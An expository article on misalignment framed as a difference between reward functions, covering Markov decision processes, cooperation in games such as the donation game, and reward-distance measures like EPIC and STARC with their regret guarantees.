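# Misalignment as a difference between reward functions, and when it breaks cooperation

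## Agents, rewards and games

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each event or outcome, and an agent acts to make its expected total reward large. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, describe an agent's goal this way. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on several parties, use payoffs for much the same purpose. Together, the two fields provide a definite account of misalignment as a difference between the parties' reward functions, whether the parties are a person and an AI system or two AI systems. How can this difference be written down, and what can be predicted from it about how well the parties will do when they work together?

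### One agent

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; actions; a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts; a reward function; and a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return of a policy is the discounted total of the rewards it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

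*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. At each step the agent tries to move left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, no other move earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is always to move right. Let V be the best expected return from the middle cell. Moving right earns 1 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 the agent stays in the middle cell, and its return from there is discounted to 0.9V. So V = 0.8 + 0.18V, which gives V ≈ 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 from the left-hand cell, which is one step further away.

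Regret is how much less a policy earns, under a given reward function, than the best available policy. Always moving left earns nothing in this corridor, so its regret from the middle cell is the full 0.976. If the reward function instead gave 1 for every step ending in the left-hand cell, always moving left would be the best policy and have zero regret, even though the corridor and the agent's behaviour would be the same. A regret figure therefore means little unless one knows whose reward function it uses. When a human and an AI have different reward functions, a policy with zero regret under the AI's can earn nothing under the human's.

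### Several agents

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. A payoff is the one-shot counterpart of total reward. A payoff matrix represents a two-player game, with a row for each strategy of one player, a column for each strategy of the other, and both players' payoffs in each cell. A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another, so no player can gain by changing only its own.

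Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but some games have none otherwise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces the players choose, the loser would do better by switching, and the only equilibrium has each player choosing heads with probability one half.

An equilibrium is stable, but the players may still do badly in it. Welfare, the sum or average of the players' payoffs, measures how well they do. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the average. The donation game shows how far welfare at an equilibrium can fall below what the players could achieve. Two players choose simultaneously whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 3.

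| | Second player gives | Second player withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First player gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first player's payoff is listed first in each cell. If the second player gives, the first player earns 2 by giving and 3 by withholding. If the second player withholds, the first player earns −1 by giving and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases, because giving lowers the first player's own payoff by 1 and does not affect whether the second player gives. The same is true for the second player, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to withhold. Each then earns 0, when each would have earned 2 if both had given.

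In its general form, the game has a cost c and a larger benefit b. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) describes it as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. It is special because defecting gains a player the same amount, c, whatever the other player does. The gain varies in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Garrido-Merchán uses, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 0. Defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

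The result also holds for agents that learn the one-shot donation game from experience instead of reasoning it out. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that, at any exploration rate, mutual withholding is the only pattern in which each agent's behaviour is a best response to the other's.

All of this assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about. If one player cared how the other fared, the table would have different numbers and describe a different game. The next table keeps the donation game's rules and changes only what each player counts as its payoff.

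| Outcome | Each counts the sum of both | Each counts only its own | Each counts its own minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −4, 4 |
| Only the second gives | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 4, −4 |
| Neither gives | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each player counts the sum of both payoffs, this becomes a common-payoff game, in which all players have the same payoffs, and giving is better by 2 whatever the other does. If each counts their own payoff minus the other's, it becomes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always an equal loss for the other, and giving is worse by 4. The original game is mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) credits this classification to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960.

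Both players also withhold in the zero-sum version, but this is not a failure of cooperation, because no outcome would have made both better off. Cooperation can break down only where there was something to gain from it, which is the case in most situations. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places mixed motives in the broad middle of the range between common interest and pure conflict, and finds that pure conflict is a small part of that range. Symmetric goals are not enough for common interest, since two agents who want the same prize have opposed interests if only one can win it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count interests as common only if the agents rank the outcomes identically, as team-mates do when they can win a prize only together.

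A matrix describes a single decision. The standard model for agents that act over time in a shared world is the Markov game, which Du and colleagues define as a Markov decision process in which the next state depends on all the agents' actions and each agent has its own reward function over the shared states and joint actions. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best response is the optimal policy for that process. This no longer holds when the other agents are also learning, because the process then changes as the agent learns.

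Agents in a Markov game can have conflicting interests even when their immediate rewards are identical. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive no immediate reward. If both choose 0, they move to a state worth 10 to the first agent and nothing to the second. Any other combination leads to a state worth nothing to the first and 10 to the second. With a discount of 0.9, they are in effect playing a game with payoffs of (9, 0) if both choose 0 and (0, 9) otherwise.

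### Human and AI, agent and agent

An AI agent's reward function can be compared with that of its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, or with that of another agent. The first comparison tests whether the agent wants what its principal wants, and economists call the difficulties of this relationship the principal-agent problem. The second tests whether the two agents want the same things. Sourbut and colleagues use "control" for the relationship between agent and principal and "cooperation" for the one between agents. They divide each into alignment, meaning how similar the preferences are, and capability, meaning how well the agents pursue them. In their example of two self-driving cars, there is a control problem if a car takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the coast. If both cars do as their passengers wish and jam the same road, that is a cooperation problem.

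Good control of AI agents does not ensure that they cooperate. Suppose two people each send an agent to play the donation game, and each agent's reward function exactly matches its principal's payoff. Both agents withhold, so each person gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, the loss would be too, even though each agent would still be perfectly aligned with its principal. Hammond and colleagues likewise argue that, in AI deployment generally, aligning agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

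If both agents instead maximise the sum of the two payoffs, both give and each person gets 2, even though neither agent has its principal's reward function any more. If only one agent maximises the sum, its principal gets −1.

### Three causes of failure

A bad joint result is weak evidence that the parties wanted different things, because it can also come from missing information, a lack of skill or poor coordination. Different rewards can be enough to cause one, though. In the donation game, both players can know the whole payoff table and calculate without error, and they still end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Hammond and colleagues make similar distinctions. They reserve "conflict" for agents with different goals, use "miscoordination" for agents that fail despite sharing a goal, and treat private information and incompetence as separate factors.

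Agents can lack information even when their rewards are identical. In assistance games, for example, a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more everyday case, in which groups of four AI agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each of the decisive facts was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups running the model Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so poor judgement did not explain the failures. But the agents could talk to each other, so some of the failures must have come from agents not volunteering what they knew or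 not pressing it, which means that in practice a lack of information is hard to separate from a lack of skill.

Coordination can fail even when nothing is hidden. Suppose two people have agreed to meet but forgot to say at which of two stations. Each gets 1 if they choose the same station and 0 if they do not. Meeting at either station is an equilibrium with the same payoffs, so two people who guess will miss each other half the time. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version, where two players win only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. People do much better because they converge on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100, which Schelling called focal points.

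Aharon and colleagues found that language models often match or beat people at such tasks, but do worse than people where the obvious answer depends on culture. More reasoning did not help. When one model reasoned at length, it often ended up picking the first item on a list whose order the experimenters had shuffled.

Cooperation also depends on whether the players need to choose the same action or different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one-shot games without communication. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium benchmark. Many models did well when both copies gained by choosing the same action, but several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 when both gained by choosing different actions. Two copies that reason identically tend to make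 the same choice, even when they need to choose differently.

Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows that learning from experience can also mislead agents that share a payoff. Each cell below gives the payoff that both agents receive.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

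A planner who controlled both agents would choose A for each and earn 10. But an agent whose partner is still trying actions at random averages −3.33 from A, −4.67 from B and 1.33 from C. So both agents settle on C, where neither gains by changing its action alone, and earn 4. Their regret is 6, even though their rewards are identical.

Telling the causes apart matters because the remedies differ. If the two travellers can exchange one message, one names a station and the other goes there, and neither has a reason to lie or change the plan. A message doesn't help in the donation game, because withholding is the best response whether or not the other player has promised to give. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another, but they warn that conflict may get worse as systems become more capable. The results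 of Sinishaw and colleagues fit the first prediction only loosely. The two most advanced models they tested did best in the two-player games, but among the smaller models, size did not predict success.

Many real cases mix the causes. In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Meeting at the opera is worth 2 to the opera lover and 1 to the other person, meeting at the football is worth the reverse, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. They meet in two of the game's equilibria. In the third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they miss each other with probability 5/9. Each then expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the other's favourite. A message would help here too, though each would want to be the one who sends it.

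## Measuring the difference between two reward functions

The Euclidean, or L₂, distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently an agent should act under them. In a finite problem, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. The L₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two such lists. In the three-cell corridor, the reward function R is 1 for the step into the right-hand cell and 0 for every other transition. The L₂ distance from R to 100R is 99, although an agent has no reason to act differently under the two. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.02, although one rewards reaching the right-hand cell and the other punishes it. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject the L₂ distance for this reason.

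Researchers usually compared two reward functions by training a policy on one and scoring it by the other. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain why this can mislead. Training takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may only mean that the training failed, while a good score may only mean that the reward functions agree about the situations that came up in the test. They proposed comparing the reward functions directly, after removing differences that don't affect what an agent should do.

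### Differences that do not matter

A reward function ranks policies by their expected return. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking stays the same.

Potential shaping changes the rewards more thoroughly. It takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

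for each transition from state s to state s′ by action a. Over a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each step's positive term cancels the next step's negative term, and in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

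In the corridor, let Φ be 1 in the middle cell and 0 in the other two. Moving from the left cell to the middle now gives a reward of 0.9. From the middle, moving to the right cell gives 0, staying gives −0.1, and moving back to the left gives −1. These rewards look very different from R, but they lower every return from the middle cell by exactly 1. The return from always moving right falls from 0.976 to −0.024, and the return from always moving left falls from 0 to −1. The regret of always moving left is therefore still 0.976.

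The remaining change is redistribution over next states. If an action can lead to several states, only the average reward over those states affects a policy's expected return. Two reward functions differ by redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where E is the average over next states S′, weighted by their probabilities. In the corridor, moving right from the middle succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 1, so it earns 0.8 on average. A reward function that paid 0.5 for success and 2 for failure would also average 0.8. Redistribution can also alter the reward of an impossible transition by any amount.

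*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if scaling, shaping and redistribution, in any order, turn one into the other. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

Agreement on the best policies is a weaker condition, and many more changes to a reward function preserve it. It would be enough if agents always found a best policy and the environment never changed. But training often stops short of a best policy, and then the reward function's ranking of the other policies matters.

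Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so two reward functions that differ by it in one environment may not be equivalent in another. Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that would hold in unseen environments, so they count two reward functions as equivalent only if they differ by scaling and shaping, which preserve the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

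### EPIC

The measure of Gleave and colleagues is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same however the original was shaped:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over them. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. If shaping has lowered R(s, a, s′) by Φ(s), it has also lowered the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the leftover constant.

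EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard versions, over transitions drawn from a "coverage distribution". Correlation ignores positive scaling. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfectly correlated reward functions, 1 for exactly opposed ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

In an example adapted from Gleave and colleagues, a human values three options, A, B and C, at 2, 1 and 0, and an AI values them at 2, 0 and 1. In a single choice like this, shaping can only add a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation, so the Pearson distance is enough. Subtracting the average of 1 from each value gives 1, 0 and −1 for the human and 1, −1 and 0 for the AI. The products of the paired values add up to 1, and the squares in each list add up to 2, so the correlation is 1/2. The distance is √((1 − 1/2)/2) = 0.5.

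When A is available, the AI picks it and the human loses nothing. When it isn't, the AI picks C, and the human gets 0 instead of the 1 that B would have given. The table compares this AI with others.

| AI's values for A, B, C | Correlation with the human's | Distance | Human's loss, A available | Human's loss, A unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0.9, 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
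| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The AIs in the middle rows are at different distances but cause the same losses, because an AI that only slightly prefers C to B still picks C. So the distance does not predict the loss in any one situation.

The correlation also depends on which options it covers. The human and the AI with values 2, 0, 1 are perfectly correlated over A and B alone, so their distance is 0, but they are exactly opposed over B and C alone, so their distance is 1.

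The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues makes this dependence on coverage explicit. Let π_A and π_B be best policies for reward functions R_A and R_B. The regret of following π_B, judged by R_A, is at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the L₂ size of R_A. K is a number large enough that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

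With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, the factor multiplying ‖R_A‖₂ · D can be as large as 1.3 million, so the bound is far too loose to predict the actual regret. It does establish that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, under any transition probabilities that meet the coverage condition.

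Gleave and colleagues also tested the distance in a maze where an agent must steer round a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward function's EPIC distance from the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward function and scored them by the true one, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

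| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
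| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned reward functions, a small distance went with a good score in both mazes, whichever policy supplied the transitions. The researchers designed Mirage to be misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, which it rewards more than the real one. The expert never goes near the false goal and the random policy rarely does, so Mirage looks almost perfect on transitions from either policy. Yet an agent trained on it does about as badly as any in the table. Only the mixture reveals the difference, because it gets past the wall and also wanders.

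### STARC

EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot happen in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since such transitions may become possible after deployment. But a learned reward function can give arbitrary rewards for transitions unlike any in its training data. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which works like EPIC but draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities. They recommend it when those probabilities will not change much between evaluation and deployment.

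Skalse and colleagues also fix the environment, and set out what a distance should guarantee there. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁, and call the difference between the highest and lowest possible J₁ its range. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two reward functions and any policies π₁ and π₂ where R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (range of J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

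If R₁ is the human's reward function and R₂ is the AI's, the left side is how much the human loses when the AI switches to a policy that is no worse under R₂. A sound distance puts an upper limit on this loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst expected reward the human could get under R₁.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies of this kind has

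J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (range of J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two reward functions that each give all policies the same expected return. A small value of a sound distance rules out large losses, while a large value of a complete distance means that a large loss is possible.

These definitions cover every change of policy that the AI would accept, including changes that don't take it to its best policy. For example, the AI that values A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1 is indifferent between getting C for certain and tossing a coin between A and B, since both are worth 1 to it. Exchanging the coin toss for C lowers the human's expected reward by 1.5 out of a range of 2, even though A is available throughout. An AI that was still learning might end up with C, though one that always found its best policy never would.

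EPIC is not sound, because its bound scales with the size of the reward function, while soundness requires a bound that scales with the range of returns. Suppose a human's and an AI's reward functions both give 1,000 to a jump that is physically impossible, and give small, exactly opposite rewards to everything that can happen. If the coverage distribution includes the jump, the correlation is close to 1 and the EPIC distance is close to 0, but the AI will still do whatever is worst for the human. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds only because the 1,000 makes ‖R_A‖₂ so large that the bound allows this outcome.

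EPIC is not complete either, because it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies the same way. In the corridor, for example, suppose one function gives a reward of 1 when a move right from the middle cell succeeds and 0 when it fails, while the other gives 0.5 for success and 2 for failure. Under both, a policy's return depends only on how often and how soon it tries that move, so the rankings are the same. EPIC still assigns the two functions a positive distance, because it corrects for scaling and shaping but not for redistribution.

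DARD has a similar fault. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment where the agent cycles through three states regardless of its actions. All policies are therefore equally good, but the DARD distance between two reward functions that disagree only about impossible transitions can still be positive.

Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect, regret is always zero, however different the reward functions are. Skalse and colleagues achieve completeness only by tying the distance to one environment, so the distance changes when the environment does. In the A, B, C example, a STARC distance of 0.5 becomes 1 once A is unavailable. EPIC is meant for cases where nobody knows which environment the agent will end up in, while STARC gives stronger guarantees about a known environment.

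STARC is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it names a family of distances built in much the same way as EPIC. The first step gives all reward functions that differ by shaping or redistribution the same standard version. One formula that does so uses any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return of π from state s, and the average is over the next states that action a can lead to. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

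Suppose π always moves left in the corridor. Its return under R is zero everywhere, so the standard version of R gives 0.8 for moving right from the middle cell and 0 for everything else. The reward function that gives 0.5 for success and 2 for failure has the same standard version, as does the shaped one, which gives 0.9 for reaching the middle and −1 for stepping back.

The next step divides the standard version by its size, unless it is zero everywhere, to remove the effect of positive scaling. The last step measures an ordinary distance between the two results.

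Researchers can choose how to measure size and distance. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) take the version of each reward function with the smallest L₂ size and divide it by that size. They then take half the L₂ distance between the two results, which gives a number between 0 and 1. For A, B and C it is 0.5, the same as the Pearson distance. Sourbut and colleagues standardise payoffs in a similar way to compare players in delegation games.

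Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They also proved that any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

Geometry helps explain why. A policy can be described by a list of how often it is expected to make each transition, with later transitions discounted. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that transition and adding the results gives the policy's return. If each list is treated as a point, the lists for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function defines a direction in which return rises. If two reward functions have the same direction, any policy change that raises return under one also raises it under the other. The wider the angle between the directions, the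 more return can fall under one while rising under the other, and STARC distances measure that angle up to constant factors.

### How well the distances predict regret

Constant factors can be large, so we cannot tell from the theorems which distance is most useful in practice. Skalse and colleagues therefore generated random problems with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair, they calculated the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward function. They then checked how closely each of 223 measures tracked this regret.

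The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same L₂ measures of size and distance. Replacing L₂ with L₁, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, raised the STARC figure to 0.873. Other choices could lower the correlation sharply. It was 0.052 for EPIC's standard version with one combination of measures based on the largest single difference.

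Skalse and colleagues compared a simulated robot arm's true reward function with four others. They had to estimate the distances by sampling, on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 2 (opposite).

| Compared with the true reward function | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same function with random shaping | 0.90 |
| One that also rewards reaching a second target | 1.26 |
| A random function | 1.38 |
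| Its exact opposite | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0. It is probably higher because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so sampling noise can only increase it. In large environments, a STARC estimate may be good enough to tell which of two reward functions is closer to a third, but the number itself means little.

Sampling also causes problems for EPIC. On a grid of 100 cells there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, examined how EPIC's averages behave when most transitions are missing from the data. They shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times in a problem with eight states. EPIC should have given the same standard value every time, and it did when the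 data were complete. The standard deviation of the values was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, has eight terms where EPIC has four. Most of its averages use only next states that follow in the data, and it comes with an upper bound on regret. In tests that included the game StarCraft II, it was better at assigning small distances between reward functions inferred from the same agent and large ones between those inferred from different agents.

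Nyanhongo and colleagues did not extend STARC, because its standard versions require the expected returns of a policy. They argue that calculating these returns can take about as much computation as the training that direct comparison was meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues say their STARC distances take little computation. The distances require the returns of only one fixed policy, which could be random, but in a large environment a neural network still has to learn those returns.

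All these distances also require both reward functions, and nobody can write down a person's. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) avoids the problem with a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of possible courses of events with a person's ranking. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the courses being compared start from the same distribution of states, because shaping shifts each return by an amount that depends on the starting state.

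In theoretical work, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a STARC distance to study errors in rewards inferred from behaviour, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Empirical work mostly uses EPIC, even though its guarantees are weaker. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predictions of an agent's progress on a task. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that estimate progress from images. Fine-tuning brought those models closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

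*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, suggests caution about such scores. It studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots. The systems train a policy on each function, keep the best function and revise it. The paper measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the benchmark's own, which the language model never saw. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions.

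The language model's reward functions were clearly related to the benchmark's, but the ones closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on four others. If distance were a useful predictor, the correlation would have been strongly negative. Five rounds of revision also did not bring the reward functions any closer to the benchmark's on the arm tasks. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in 1 and rose in 10.

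This does not contradict the regret bound, which concerns the best policies for each reward function. The robots had limited training, and a reward function further from the benchmark's may be easier to learn from. Coverage may also have mattered, because the researchers measured distance over transitions made by a competent policy. Gleave and colleagues' Mirage shows how much that can miss.

### Other agents who respond

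The guarantees for EPIC and STARC cover one agent in an environment that does not react to the agent's reward function. Skalse and colleagues call multi-agent settings a particularly interesting extension because they introduce dynamics that single-agent problems lack.

The donation game shows what can go wrong. A player who gives earns 2 if the other player gives and −1 if the other withholds. A player who withholds earns 3 or 0 in the same two cases. Suppose a second reward function changes only the rewards for giving, to 4 and −3. If the other player gives half the time regardless of what the first player does, giving averages 0.5 and withholding averages 1.5 under both reward functions. The two functions then differ only by redistribution, so the STARC distance between them is zero.

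If the other player starts giving every time, withholding still earns more than giving under the original reward function (3 versus 2), but giving earns more under the altered one (4 versus 3). If both players have the altered reward function, mutual giving becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual withholding.

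## Measuring how far the players of a game agree

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure numerically how aligned the players of a game are. If common-payoff games count as fully aligned and constant-sum games (where the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome) count as fully opposed, what number should a game in between, such as the donation game, get?

Turner suggested that the measure should be highest in common-payoff games and lowest in constant-sum games. It should stay the same if one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to them, because neither changes what the player prefers. Turner also suggested that the measure should allow one player to be more aligned with its partner than the partner is with it. If one player always gives and the other always withholds, only the first seems to be aligned with the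 other.

The last requirement concerns the players' behaviour, which a payoff table doesn't show. Jacob Stavrianos, who worked on the problem with Turner, therefore distinguished global measures, which depend only on the game, from local measures, which also depend on the players' strategies. A local measure becomes global if a rule, such as "use the Nash equilibrium", determines the strategies.

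The requirements conflict in one trivial case. If both players get −1 whatever they do, the game is common-payoff and constant-sum, so it should have both the highest and the lowest value. Several of the proposed measures are undefined for this game.

### Payoff correlation

One simple proposal is the Pearson correlation between the two players' payoffs across the cells of the table. EPIC uses the same statistic to compare reward functions. The correlation is 1 in a common-payoff game and −1 in a constant-sum game, and rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change it.

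In the donation game, each player's payoffs average 1. When both give, only the first gives, only the second gives, and neither gives, the first player's payoffs differ from that average by 1, −2, 2 and −1 respectively, and the second player's by 1, 2, −2 and −1. The products of the paired differences add up to −6, and the squares of each player's differences add up to 10, so the correlation between the two players' payoffs is −6/10, or −0.6.

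Researchers who study learning in games already use this number to describe how competitive a game is. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated payoff tables at random and looked for cycles of best responses, like the one in matching pennies. With 10 moves per player and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycles. In simulated games with 20 moves, the number of moves in cycles was a good predictor of how often six learning algorithms failed to settle at an equilibrium. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports a similar pattern in games with two moves per player. Games like matching pennies are more common when the correlation is negative, and games with several equilibria are more common when it is positive.

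These results hold on average across many games, but a single game can be quite different. For example, the donation game has a strongly negative correlation but no cycle, because withholding is always the best response.

Outcomes that nobody would choose can also dominate the correlation. Suppose the first player gets a third option that leaves both players with −100 whatever the second player does. The first player has no reason to choose it, and both players still withhold at the only equilibrium. But the correlation rises from −0.6 to 0.999, because the largest differences between outcomes now affect both players alike.

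Turner raised this problem of giving every outcome equal weight, along with two others. One is that correlation is symmetric. If the first player counts the sum of both payoffs and the second counts only its own, the correlation is 0.45 in both directions, even though only the first player cares about the other. The other is that correlation ignores behaviour, so it is −0.6 whether the players give or withhold. Weighting each outcome by how often it happens doesn't solve this, because if both players always withhold, their payoffs never vary and the correlation is undefined.

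### The coordination and alignment inequalities

Stavrianos and Turner started from what the players could achieve together. They noted that, in any game,

total payoff achieved ≤ best possible total ≤ sum of the players' individual best payoffs

The first part is called the coordination inequality and the second the alignment inequality. In the donation game, the players' total payoff is 0 at equilibrium, and the best possible total is 4, when both give. Each player's individual best is 3, from withholding while the other gives. These bests sum to 6, but the players cannot both get 3 at once.

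Their alignment measure is the best possible total payoff minus the sum of each player's best payoff, which is 4 − 6 = −2 here. It is zero when some outcome gives every player their own best payoff, as in any common-payoff game. In a constant-sum game, every outcome has the best possible total, so the whole gap between that total and the sum of the players' best payoffs counts as misalignment.

The size of the gap depends on the units. Multiplying every payoff in the donation game by a thousand would change the gap from −2 to −2,000. Matching pennies also has a gap of −2 if the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, although it is a zero-sum game and the donation game is not. Standardising the payoffs first, as Sourbut and colleagues do in their measure of collective alignment, would remove the dependence on units.

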